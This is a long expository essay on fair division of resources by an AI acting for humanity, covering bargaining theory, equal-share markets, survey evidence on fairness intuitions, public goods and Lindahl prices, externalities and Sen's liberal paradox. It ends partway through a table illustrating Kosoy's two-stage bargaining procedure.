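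A threat point need not depend on the parties' strength. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for bargaining between moral theories: the worst outcome for each side, the lottery, and doing nothing. They note that there may be no fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree, so the task is to find a point that makes the results reasonable. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, met the same difficulty when it modelled bargaining among moral theories. The designers of an AI acting for humanity face a similar problem. If they pick equal division as the threat point because it looks fair, they are already relying on a judgement about fair shares, which they could have used directly.

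### What people think when the numbers are the same

Bargaining theory uses only utilities, so two problems with the same feasible set and threat point must have the same answer, whatever the parties are dividing and whatever their reasons for wanting it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested whether people agree with this. They put questions at the end of an entrance examination for the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, and most respondents were between 18 and 23.

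In one question, Jones and Smith divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and care only about getting a certain vitamin from them. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. This is almost the problem of Ana and Ben, with Jones in Ana's place. Other versions keep each person's utility function the same but change the reason for it. In one, Jones and Smith differ in taste. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to fifty cents a pound for either. In another, they differ in their beliefs about how much of the vitamin each fruit contains, and nobody knows who is right.

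| Grapefruit for Jones and Smith | Rules that choose this division | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6, avocados also split | Identical shares | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 and 6, avocados to Smith | Bargaining over the grapefruit alone | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 and 4, avocados to Smith | Kalai–Smorodinsky from nothing; helping the worse-off person most | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 and 3, avocados to Smith | Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky from equal shares | 8% | 24% | 4% |
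| 12 and 0, avocados to Smith | CEEI; Nash from nothing; largest total utility | 2% | 35% | 7% |

The groups had 163, 122 and 145 people. The last two rows compare equal division as a starting point for trade (CEEI) with equal division as a threat point for bargaining. When the men differed in their tastes, CEEI was the most popular answer, chosen by 35% compared with 24% for bargaining. When they differed in their needs, 82% chose the division that gives both men 800 milligrams, and very few chose either CEEI or bargaining.

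Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced the amount of vitamin that Smith's metabolism extracts to 20 milligrams per fruit. Equalizing vitamins then requires giving him 8 of the 12 grapefruit and all the avocados, and 82% still chose that. At 9.1 milligrams he would need 10 grapefruit, and only 38% chose to equalize. When the 20 was instead the number of cents Smith would pay per pound, 6% chose to equalize and 47% chose the CEEI division. People seem willing to compensate for a poor metabolism, within limits, but not for a weak liking for fruit. This is close to Dworkin's view of expensive tastes, and it counts against Cohen's claim that the two cases are alike when neither man chose his condition.

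The needs result raises a concern about using equal shares with trade to specify AI values, because a person with an expensive illness could end up far worse off than everyone else. Most people would probably find that unjust, though Dworkin's insurance is meant to deal with such cases. Disagreements over whether to fill a galaxy or leave it wild look more like the tastes question, where there is no shared scale such as milligrams. Some cases are hard to classify as needs or tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention Dworkin's sculptor, who requires very expensive materials and might count as having a need, a taste or a talent.

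The beliefs question matters less for the proposal, because idealized values are supposed to remove mistaken beliefs. Both men would want to trade away from identical shares, so preventing the trade looks like coercion. But each believes the trade would harm the other, and a decent person might refuse it for that reason. If the AI worked from people's present beliefs, it would carry out many trades that each side expected to hurt the other.

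There was also a question in which Jones and Smith differ in need, as they do in the vitamin question, but for another reason. Grapefruit now contain only vitamin F and avocados only vitamin G. Jones needs F, and his body must use half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of it. Smith needs only G. The feasible pairs of utilities are exactly those of the earlier vitamin question, so every rule that works in utility space has to choose the same pair for both. The 110 people who answered did not:

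| Utilities of Jones and Smith | Original vitamin question | Two-vitamin question |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 8% | 2% |
| 600 and 900 | 0% | 23% |
| 800 and 800 | 82% | 37% |
| 900 and 750 | 8% | not offered |
| 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 38% |

A likely explanation for the last row is that 1,200 and 600 now means giving Jones all the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith, and giving each man 6 avocados, so the fruit they both need is split evenly. In the original question, the same utilities meant giving Jones all the grapefruit, which both men could use.

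This result counts against the view that fairness depends only on utilities. But it doesn't support CEEI, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit, because CEEI also picks 1,200 and 600 in both questions. The respondents were a few hundred young Israelis who may have thought they were solving an exam problem, although a group of economists gave nearly the same answers to the needs question. Respondents could choose only from the divisions that the rules pick. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) still criticizes theorists for choosing criteria without settling which of them represent human values.

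### Roemer's argument and Scanlon's reply

The economist John Roemer made the theoretical version of this objection in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). He thought an adequate theory of justice has to be based on the "names" of goods, that is, on what people are dividing as well as how much utility they get from it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in a reply published alongside it, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), agreed with the criticism of bargaining theory. But he disagreed with a theorem in Roemer's article that is more troubling for equal shares than for bargaining.

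Roemer described each problem by the amounts of the goods and the parties' utility functions, and left out the names. He required a rule for dividing goods to be efficient, to treat identical parties alike, to vary smoothly, and never to lower anyone's utility when there is more to divide. He also required consistency of resource allocation across dimensions (CONRAD). The only rule that meets all these conditions makes the parties' utilities equal. Someone who wants equal resources and accepts the conditions must therefore accept equal welfare, the view that Dworkin rejected.

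To illustrate CONRAD, suppose Ana and Ben divide one unit of land and one unit of water. Ana wants only land, and her utility is the amount she has. Ben needs both, and his utility is the square root of his land times his water. Under CEEI, Ana spends her whole token on land, while Ben spends half of his on each. Land costs one and a half tokens, so Ana gets two thirds of it, and Ben gets a third and all the water.

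Suppose there is only the land to divide, and Ben's utility is the square root of his land. Each division of the land then gives Ana and Ben the same utilities as it did in the first problem once Ben had all the water. CONRAD therefore requires the same division as before, two thirds to Ana and one third to Ben. CEEI splits the land in half, because there is nothing else to buy. A rule that equalizes utilities satisfies CONRAD here, since it gives Ana about 62% of the land in both problems.

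Roemer motivated the condition with a story about Andrea and Bob, in which the utility people get from corn depends on their endorphins. If a hidden resource in Bob's body makes him worse off, someone who believes in equal resources should presumably count that resource. Similarly, if Ben has no water to divide because his body makes its own, perhaps that water should count as part of his share.

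Scanlon's objection is that CONRAD applies whether or not any hidden resource exists. In the second problem there may be no water anywhere, and Ben's utility may just rise more slowly as he gets more land. The condition doesn't distinguish these cases because the description doesn't name the resources. The natural reason for treating them alike is that only utility matters, which a believer in equal resources denies. Scanlon made a similar point about growth: a believer in equal resources should require that nobody's share shrinks when there is more to divide, but need not guarantee that everyone's utility rises.

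This seems right, and if so, violating Roemer's conditions is not a problem for CEEI. But Scanlon's reply also raises a difficulty for the proposal. CEEI uses only information about which goods each party would swap for which others, so it treats a holy site and a holiday resort alike if the parties would give up the same things for them. It discards less information than bargaining theory does, since it keeps track of who gets what, but like bargaining theory it doesn't distinguish needs from tastes.

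Scanlon thinks people should argue about which resources matter by appealing to interests they share, such as food, shelter, education and the opportunity to practise a religion. Once people have a fair opportunity to practise their religions, justice requires nothing more, and it would be odd to compensate someone for belonging to a religion that makes them feel guilty. This agrees with Dworkin's reply about Paul and his photography. Scanlon's approach would be difficult to apply to distant galaxies, because the list of shared interests would have to cover what a person can do with a hundred billion stars.

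Roemer later argued in *Axiomatic bargaining theory on economic environments* (1988) that the usual conditions of bargaining theory demand more than the intuitions behind them can justify. One of Nash's conditions is that if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice should stay the same. This is plausible when the options are actual divisions of land. But when options are described only by the utilities they give people, the condition also links problems that have nothing in common except those numbers. His *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) restates Nash's conditions for actual alternatives and shows that they then hardly restrict the outcome. So the claim that reasonable conditions lead to Nash's solution depends on assuming that only utilities count.

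De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, recovers Nash's result for actual goods and gambles over them by adding the condition that the outcome shouldn't depend on the parties' preferences about things that can't happen. This condition is mild, since Ana's opinion of an impossible third kind of land has no obvious bearing on how to divide the near and far land. His result makes Nash's rule easier to defend, but it doesn't explain why people's answers about fruit depend on needs and tastes.

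### Outcomes that nobody can own

One large advantage of bargaining over equal shares is that it needs only a set of possible outcomes, the parties' utilities and a threat point. Nobody has to list the resources, decide who owns what, or choose whether to measure resources by mass or negentropy.

Suppose Ana wants to mine the whole Moon and Ben wants to leave it untouched. Each rates their own plan at 1 and the other's at 0. Giving them half each doesn't help much, because Ben cares about the Moon as a whole and not about his half. They both rate a third plan, mining only the far side, which nobody can see from Earth, at 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same numbers for two moral theories. If the threat point is the worst outcome for each side, Nash's rule picks this compromise, because the product of their ratings is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip between the extremes. It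 still picks the compromise if one of them has up to 70% of the weight. Without the far-side plan, it would choose the coin flip.

In this example, the outcome still depends heavily on the threat point. If the AI does nothing unless they agree, the Moon stays as Ben wants it, so he has nothing to gain from a deal about the Moon alone, and Ana gets nothing. She could offer him something else he wants, such as near resources, but she would have to give those up for the right to mine a Moon that neither of them owns.

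Anyone who prefers equal shares could use a market for land and energy and bargaining for indivisible questions about the world as a whole. The two outcomes would affect each other, because what Ana would want in return for leaving the Moon alone depends on how much land she already has. A single bargain over everything, with equal division as its threat point, avoids that problem, provided that the designers can say what equal division implies for the Moon.

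Some evidence also suggests that people like the kind of compromise Nash's rule produces. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people recruited online which of three health-care proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. The proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit, shorten the wait or the journey, or lengthen people's lives, by different amounts for each group. In one example, a proposal saves one group 1 dollar and each of the other two 101 dollars, while another saves every group 51 dollars. The first has the larger total savings, 203 dollars against 153, but the second has the larger product of the savings, about 133,000 against 10,000.

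Moore and colleagues generated thousands of such choices instead of picking a few striking ones. Where all the amounts were 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 cases, and with random amounts they disagreed in about 17%. Where the two disagreed, people strongly preferred the option with the larger product. One group of 102 people saw charts, and another group of 102 saw only the text. GPT-4 and other language models of the time differed from people in important ways.

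The survey is good evidence against adding up benefits, which the paper describes as the usual method in AI research, but weaker evidence about the choice between bargaining and equal shares. The amounts were in dollars, days, minutes or years, so anyone could compare the groups directly, and many people may have chosen the larger product because it was usually more equal. In the vitamin question, the division that gave Jones all the grapefruit had both the largest product and the largest sum, and only 2% chose it. The survey also measured every benefit against a baseline of no improvement, so it didn't test what people think of a bargain in which one group would be better off than the other if they reached no agreement.

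## Shared moral goals and the free-rider problem

The proof that CEEI is efficient assumes that each party cares only about its own share, but many moral goals don't fit that assumption. Someone who wants factory farming to end is glad when it ends anywhere, no matter whose resources ended it. If enough people share such a goal, equal division followed by ordinary trade can leave all of them far worse off, by their own standards, than they could be.

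### Public goods and free riding

A public good, such as a street light, is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. Each household would rather pay its share than live on a dark street, but would most like its neighbours to pay for everything. Economists call this free riding, and it is why private purchases usually provide too few street lights.

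A moral public good has the same structure, except that people value it for moral reasons, wherever it exists and whoever paid for it. Forethought gives poverty relief, animal welfare, scientific inquiry and a lower risk of human extinction as examples. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962. He wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited from its relief whoever paid for it, so people might all be willing to give, provided everyone else did.

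The name comes from *Moral public goods* by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020), which imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Suppose a noble values a coin given to the peasants at a hundredth of a coin in his own pocket, so he would lose by giving one alone. If a tax takes one coin from every noble, he loses one coin and the peasants get a thousand, which he values at ten. So every noble can favour the tax even though none would give voluntarily. Christiano concluded that compulsion makes a difference when a state feeds the hungry, and that libertarians are wrong to expect donations to do as well.

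One commenter doubted that real people resemble the nobles. Governments coordinate on pollution and arms control but seem to coordinate much less on foreign aid, which the commenter took to suggest that donors mostly want to be seen as good people. The commenter later admitted overlooking the World Bank. Forethought counts the warm glow of having helped as a private good, because only contributors feel it. People can already buy that with an equal share, so the free-rider problem arises only if people, on reflection, want the result itself.

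### A million galaxy owners

In Forethought's main example, from February 2026, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can spend it on a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or on a shared good that everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. Each values the private project a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares nothing for other people's private projects. If $y_i$ is the number of galaxies spent on person $i$'s project and $g$ is the number spent on the shared good, then

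$$u_i = y_i + \frac{g}{1000}$$

If the owners decide independently, each chooses the private project and has a utility of 1. If everyone funds the shared good, $g$ is a million and everyone has a utility of 1,000. But an owner who keeps her galaxy while the others fund the good has $1 + 999.999$, or almost 1,001, so each would prefer to be the only one who keeps hers.

Ordinary trade doesn't lead to the better outcome. If $k$ owners agree to fund the shared good, each gets $k/1000$ from the group's contributions, so any group smaller than a thousand is worse off for agreeing. An AI that looked for beneficial swaps between two parties at a time would find none and stop at a utility of 1. Common prices don't help either, because at any price for galaxies, an owner gets a thousand times more from using one for the private project than for the shared good.

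Forethought's larger model adds a third kind of spending, on basic goods such as food and shelter, which has diminishing returns. The model has 10 billion people with \$100 trillion between them. Each person's utility is $\sqrt{x} + 0.025\,y + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g$, where $x$ is spending on their basic goods, $y$ is spending on their private projects and $g$ is total spending on the shared good, all in dollars.

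| Who holds the money | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | \$400 | \$100 trillion, less \$400 | 0 |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | \$4 trillion | \$96 trillion | 0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | \$1 trillion | 0 | \$99 trillion |

After a person has spent $x$ dollars on basic goods, another dollar spent on them is worth $1/(2\sqrt{x})$. This falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar spent on private projects, when $x$ reaches 400. Without coordination, a person therefore spends \$400 of their \$10,000 on basic goods and the rest on private projects. With coordination, each dollar a person gives to the shared goal comes with a dollar from everybody else, so it is worth $10^{10} \times 5 \times 10^{-12} = 0.05$. This is more than a dollar is worth on private projects, or on basic goods beyond the first \$100.

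Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, a much smaller gain than in the galaxies example. People in this model value a dollar of private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so the shared good would get nothing if there were fewer than 5 billion people. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and a few billion is somewhat plausible. The number of people who need to hold shares depends heavily on this guess.

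### When the result changes

These results depend on the shape of the utility functions. They change if private and shared spending both have diminishing returns, for example if each of 100 people has utility $\sqrt{x_i} + \sqrt{g}$, where $x_i$ is now all of a person's private spending. One person who owned everything would spend half of it on the shared good. A hundred equal owners would spend about 1% on it if they acted separately, because each would still have pressing private wants, and about 99% if they coordinated.

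In other cases, one owner would spend more on the shared good than many coordinated owners would. Forethought gives the utility function $\min(1, x_i) + kg$, in which a person has no use for more than one unit of private goods. Suppose 500 such people divide 1,000 galaxies and $k = 0.001$. A single owner would keep one galaxy and spend 999 on the shared good. With equal shares, each person would keep one galaxy and give one, so the shared good would get 500. Coordination would not increase this, because if all 500 people also gave up their remaining galaxy, each would gain only half as much from the shared good as they lost in private goods.

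Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, regardless of how much good it does. They rarely give much more after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they thought. If people kept this habit after reflection, coordination would make shared goods cheaper but wouldn't increase the money spent on them. Forethought still considers linear preferences reasonably likely, because very rich people soon satisfy their wants that have diminishing returns and spend the rest of their money on those that don't.

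Coordination is also useful only when people's values partly overlap. If everyone's values converged completely, people would fund the same things without any agreement, and if values had nothing in common, there would be nothing to fund together. Even with partial overlap, people may prefer a smaller coalition to one that includes everyone. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values a unit of spending on the nation at a hundredth of a unit on private projects, and a unit on the universal good at a ten-thousandth. If a billion nationalists each give one unit to the nation, the total is worth 10 million private units to him, compared with only 1 million if all 10 billion people each give one unit to the universal good. The funded goal may therefore be narrower than the one most people share, and it may also be worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

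### Lindahl equilibrium

A market can pay for public goods if it charges each party a different price. Foley (1970) defined such a market in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* and named its equilibrium after Erik Lindahl, a Swedish economist who had proposed personalized taxes in 1919. Unlike in CEEI, where everyone faces the same prices and buys different amounts, prices in a Lindahl equilibrium differ between people so that everyone demands the same amount of each public good.

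Suppose each of $n$ parties has a budget of one token, and each unit of any good costs one token to produce. Let $x_j$ be the amount of good $j$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the price per unit that party $i$ pays for it. The definition in Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, then comes down to three conditions:

1. Budgets: $\sum_j p_{ij} x_j \le 1$ for every party $i$.
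2. Demand: no other amounts that party $i$ could afford at its own prices are better for it than $x$.
3. Costs: for each good, the parties' prices add up to at most one token, and to exactly one token if the good gets any funding.

Private projects fit into this market as goods that only one party values. Their owners pay the full price and everyone else pays nothing.

In the example with a million galaxies, let one token be one galaxy. The owners are all alike, so each pays a millionth of the cost of a unit of the shared good. A token spent on the private project gives an owner a utility of 1. A token spent on the shared good buys a million units, each giving a utility of 0.001, for a total of 1,000. Every owner therefore demands exactly a million units, and a million tokens pay for them. The shared good is the better choice only when there are more than a thousand owners. With 500, each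 would pay a five-hundredth of the cost, so a token would buy 500 units with a total utility of 0.5, and everyone would choose the private project.

An owner who cares less about the shared good contributes less to it. Suppose one of the million values it at a two-millionth of her private project. In equilibrium, her price is also a two-millionth, so she is indifferent about how to split her token. She contributes about half a galaxy and keeps the other half. An owner who doesn't care about the shared good contributes nothing.

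With equal budgets, no party in this market could do better by withdrawing and spending its budget alone, and no group could make all its members better off by withdrawing together. People might still find the outcome unfair. If half of the million owners don't care about helping strangers, they keep their galaxies while the other half give up theirs. Anich and Van Essen (2025), in *Just Lindahl Taxation*, note that it is easy to find Lindahl outcomes that violate our intuitions about economic justice. They suggest giving each person a schedule of prices instead of a single price. A defender of equal division could reply that the indifferent owners took nothing from anyone, but this will not satisfy those who think everyone has a duty to help.

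One of CEEI's main attractions is that people who can freely regroup in a large market for private goods end up close to it. With public goods, they need not end up close to the Lindahl outcome, however many of them there are. Suppose 500 of the million owners refuse to pay, and the other 999,500 fund the shared good. Each payer has a utility of 999.5 and each free rider has 1,000.5. If the payers left and pooled their galaxies, they would still have 999.5 each. The free riders wouldn't join an agreement in which everyone pays, because they would get only 1,000. No group can do better by withdrawing, so the threat of withdrawal doesn't force the free riders to contribute. An AI that chose the Lindahl outcome would have to defend it as fair, since it couldn't claim that free exchange would have led there.

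Foley proved that the equilibrium exists but gave no practical way to find it. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, gave what they believed was the first efficient method, for utilities that grow at least as fast as a logarithm. They were studying how residents can decide part of a city's budget, and they treated the personal prices as hypothetical, which is how an AI would use them. For linear utilities, the equilibrium maximizes the product of the parties' utilities, as it does for CEEI. Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, extended this result to all concave utilities that double when every amount doubles. For other concave utilities, they proved that a Lindahl equilibrium reaches at least about 69% of the best possible value on a measure based on that product.

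Many moral goals can absorb only a limited amount of resources. Once every factory farm has closed, more money for closing them achieves nothing. Under such limits, maximizing the product of the parties' utilities no longer gives a Lindahl equilibrium. Kroer and Peters found another formula that does, and showed that a computer can solve it efficiently when the parties' utilities are linear up to the limits.

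### Whether an AI that knows everyone's values escapes free riding

People can free ride by hiding how much they care. Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, allowed for consumers who understate their preferences, and designed tax rules to deal with them. An AI that already knew everyone's idealized values would have less need for such rules. Delacretaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025), in *Public goods, social alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG relationship*, describe Lindahl prices as the work of a fictitious auctioneer with full knowledge of values and costs, and the AI would come close to being that auctioneer. (If it had to rely on what people told it, dishonest reports would be a problem again.)

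Which deals people would accept depends on how the choice is presented as well as on their values. Every galaxy owner would choose an arrangement in which everyone contributes over one in which nobody does. But if the AI asked each owner whether she would add her galaxy to the 999,999 already promised, she would refuse, and so would everyone else. The instruction to carry out the trades that parties would accept is therefore ambiguous. To get the shared good funded, the AI has to compare whole arrangements and exclude those in which an owner keeps her galaxy while everyone else contributes. The contributions are then effectively a tax, though one that leaves each contributor much better off than if nobody had contributed.

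Forethought considered whether people could reach the same result through voluntary contracts. An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough people sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or misjudged person can block it. If 90% is enough, each person has a reason to refuse and hope that enough others sign. Forethought modelled a contract in which each signer pays a dollar, and calculated the probability of signing at which signing and refusing are equally attractive. If 1,000 people value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on their private projects, each signs about 89.5% of the time, and the contract takes effect about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1%, the contract takes effect 99% of the time. At 0.001%, it takes effect in only one case in 100,000, although each signer would pay \$1 for a benefit worth \$900.

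An AI that brings about the settlement directly avoids this problem because it needs no signatures, but people could still alter their own values. An owner who expects an AI to arrange payment from everyone who cares about the shared good could modify herself to stop caring, keep her galaxy, and be better off by her original values. If everyone did this, nobody would pay. Forethought suggests that whoever designs the deal could commit in advance to including everyone who ever cared. But people might then refuse to pay, and the designer and the payers would race to commit first.

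The remedy is more promising when the AI computes the trades, because it doesn't have to ask people anything. It could use the values they had before they knew about the arrangement. It would need good evidence about the past, and it would have to distinguish people who changed their values to avoid contributing from those who sincerely changed their minds. Idealization might help, since people who changed their values only to avoid contributing might well disown the change on reflection. But if the change was thorough enough, they may still endorse it.

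Forethought tentatively favours funding shared goods through governments that can tax people for goals they vote for. Taxation makes free riders contribute, but it also makes people pay for things they don't value, and a majority can ignore what a minority wants to fund. Computed Lindahl prices would avoid both problems but would require trusting the AI's estimate of what each person values.

Forethought also describes a route that needs no enforcement, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains a great many agents who reason alike, one agent's choice to fund a shared good or refuse is evidence that the others choose the same. Free riding would then lose its appeal, even for a single ruler of the world. This works only for people who accept that kind of reasoning and think their decisions resemble those of distant strangers.

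### Bargaining over whole futures

Bargaining over whole outcomes doesn't need personal prices, because a party's utility for a possible future already includes the value it places on shared goods in that future, whoever supplies them. With a threat point of zero, Nash's rule gives the million owners 1,000 each and leaves 500 owners with their private projects, as the Lindahl market does.

With equal division as the threat point, the results can be very different. Suppose again that half of the million owners don't care about the shared good. Without a deal, everyone would pursue their private projects and have a utility of 1. Nash's rule has to leave the indifferent owners better off than that, just as it had to leave Ben better off than his equal share. So it gives each of them about half a galaxy extra, taken from the people who care, even though the deal would have left them no worse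 off without it. A single bargain from equal division would settle private and shared goods together, but in this example the shared good gets only about 250,000 galaxies, compared with 500,000 in a Lindahl market.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, connected the two approaches with a Lindahl market in which the goods are whole outcomes. Everyone gets the same amount of play money and buys chances of outcomes at personal prices. In their example, half of a town wants project A and half wants project B. Certainty of their favourite project would cost each person 2, and the other project is free to them. Each person has one unit of money, so everyone demands a fifty-fifty lottery. Envy-freeness is hard to apply here because everyone gets the same lottery and people differ only in what they pay for.

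Because only one whole outcome can happen, the market can have several equilibria. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that each equilibrium matches a Nash bargain from some suitable threat point, and vice versa. The market therefore turns the difficulty of choosing a threat point into one of choosing among equilibria. Suppose Ann likes a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Ann gets the peanut butter cake, but Bob could get all of the chocolate cake in one equilibrium and only half of it in another. A later version, *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2026), extends the result to parties whose welfare has unequal weights. The 2020 model assumes that no outcome is worse for anyone than having no agreement, so it doesn't cover cases where a party uses its galaxy for something others abhor.

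## When people care how others use their shares

Suppose Ana and Ben each own one galaxy. Ana fills hers with gardens. Ben turns his into a game reserve where people hunt animals that feel pain, which Ana thinks is terribly wrong. To Ana, a galaxy of gardens is worth 10 and a galaxy of hunting is worth -6. Ben values his galaxy at 10 with hunting and at 9 without. Ana ends up with 4 and Ben with 10.

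CEEI leads to this result because there is only one kind of good, so equal budgets buy one galaxy each. But if Ana gave Ben a fifth of her galaxy and he stopped hunting, she would have 8 and he would have 10.8. The proof that CEEI is efficient relied on the claim that anyone who does better must hold a share they could not have afforded. Here Ana does better with a smaller share, because the improvement happens in Ben's galaxy.

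Economists call the effect of the hunting on Ana an externality, meaning an effect of one party's use of its share on how well another party's values are satisfied. Externalities can also be good. *Externalities in Chore Division* (2023) gives the example of vaccination, which protects the people around the person who gets it. The shared moral goals of the last section are good externalities that reach everyone. (If a billion people hated the hunting, stopping it would itself be such a goal, and each of them would hope that the others paid Ben.)

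### Envy when shares affect other people

Ben's galaxy would be worth no more to Ana than her own, so she doesn't envy him and the division passes the envy test. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) notes that most work on fair division assumes that people get value only from what they receive themselves.

The usual repair has Ana compare whole outcomes instead of single shares. Let $\pi$ be a division, and let $\pi^{i \leftrightarrow j}$ be the same division with the shares of $i$ and $j$ swapped. In *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2023), a division is envy-free if

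$$V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\pi^{i \leftrightarrow j}) \quad \text{for all parties } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $V_i$ is the value that party $i$ places on the whole division. Suppose Ben's share includes a relic that Ana has no use for but fears he will destroy. The ordinary test finds no envy, because the relic adds nothing to what his share would be worth to her. The swap test does find envy, because she would rather have the relic in her own hands.

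The swap test doesn't capture Ana's objection to the hunting, though. If Ana and Ben exchanged galaxies, Ben would hunt in the other one. Even if they exchanged the finished projects, the hunting would still go on and Ana would mind it just as much. Envy-freeness compares positions within an outcome, and Ana objects to something she would find equally bad from either position.

The theory is also less complete with externalities. Without them, indivisible items can always be divided so that setting aside a single item would end any one person's envy of another. According to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (2026), researchers first extended the model of indivisible items to externalities in 2019, and an early existence proof covered only some special cases.

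### Owners' rights and objectors' vetoes

"An equal share" doesn't specify whether Ben may do whatever he likes with his galaxy or needs Ana's permission for things she finds abhorrent. The table shows both rules, when Ben cares little about hunting and when he cares a lot. In each case the buyer pays the lowest price the seller will accept.

| Value to Ben of a galaxy without hunting | Ben may do as he likes | Ana has a veto |
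|---|---|---|
| 9 | No hunting; Ana gives Ben a ninth of her galaxy | No hunting; Ana pays nothing |
| 5 | Hunting throughout Ben's galaxy | Ben gives Ana three eighths of his galaxy and hunts in the rest |

In the first row the hunting stops under either rule, and the rule decides only who pays. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase made this point about ordinary nuisances such as noise. In the second row the rule also affects how much hunting there is. Land without hunting is worth twice as much to Ana as to Ben, so she would have to give up more than she would gain to compensate him, while he can compensate her with fairly little.

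Neither rule is attractive in general. If owners may do anything, Ana has to pay Ben to stop something she considers a crime. If objectors have a veto, any way of life needs the consent of everyone who dislikes it. Vanessa Kosoy, who defended equal division among living people, asked what would happen if most people were disgusted by gay sex and didn't want it to happen anywhere. She would rather accept things she disapproves of happening far away from her than let other people control her life.

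In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small amount of such freedom can conflict with efficiency. His example is a prude, a libertine and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself whether to read it, the libertine reads it and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer that only the prude read it.

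Sen's theorem generalizes the example. No rule that works for all possible preferences can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over at least one choice each. Equal division followed by trade avoids this conflict by letting people trade away their final say. The prude agrees to read the book if the libertine agrees not to, and the AI carries out the deal. Both prefer the outcome, though each does something only to influence the other. It is hard to be enthusiastic about such deals, and one may hope that fewer people would want them on reflection.

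### Private utopias

Kosoy's answer to nosy preferences starts from a guaranteed minimum. In a 2021 exchange with Wei Dai, she argued that any reasonable way of combining people's values should do at least as well as giving every person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as its owner wants. Each utopia could contain any number of people created by the AI, and friends could merge theirs. Nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. She thinks this would be close to the best possible outcome for most people, because they care little about what happens far away.

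Dai wasn't sure how competition for status, which he saw as a large part of people's lives, could continue in isolated worlds. He also worried that owners might create imagined enemies to punish, or low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy conceded that owners might do this and that some of the utopias would be bad, but said she would still much prefer them to extinction. She described them as a lower bound that is easy to imagine, and probably not the best outcome available.

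Dai also thought that such a lower bound could be nearly worthless on some moral views. He guessed that, for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, private utopias lie about midway between extinction and the best future on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the best future contained $10^{40}$ happy lives and the bottom of the scale stood for one, the midpoint would be $10^{20}$ lives, or one part in $10^{20}$ of the best future. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is really a utilitarian, and that if people turned out to be utilitarians, combining their values would produce a universe that utilitarians like. Dai isn't a utilitarian either, but he doesn't yet know what his values should be and doesn't want to find out too late.

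Dai's worry about people created to be mistreated also applies to equal division, because someone who owns a galaxy could create such people there. The created people would hold no shares of their own.

### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

Dai asked why a large group that wanted to punish simulated copies of some hated person wouldn't outweigh that person's objection. Kosoy responded with a formal four-step procedure. It represents an outcome as $(x_1, \dots, x_n, y)$, where $x_i$ is everything that party $i$ experiences and $y$ is everything that people care about but no party observes directly. Party $i$'s utility $u_i$ may depend on the whole outcome.

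1. Replace each utility function with a version that ignores what other parties experience. Kosoy calls this "denosing":

$$(D_i u_i)(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'_{-i}} u_i(x_i, x'_{-i}, y)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ stands for the other parties' experiences. Party $i$ judges each outcome as if those experiences were exactly as $i$ would like.

2. Bargain with the denosed functions, taking everyone's death as the threat point. Call the result $\mu_0$. It may be a lottery over outcomes.
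3. Work out how good $\mu_0$ is for each party according to its true utility function. These numbers form a new threat point.
4. Bargain again from the new threat point, this time with the true utility functions.

Suppose that in Sen's example there are two copies of the book, so that both men can read it. The prude starts at 3, and loses 1 if he reads it and 2 if the libertine does. The libertine starts at 0, and gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if the prude does.

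| Who reads | Prude, true utility | Libertine, true utility | Prude, denosed | Libertine, denosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Prude only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Libertine only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
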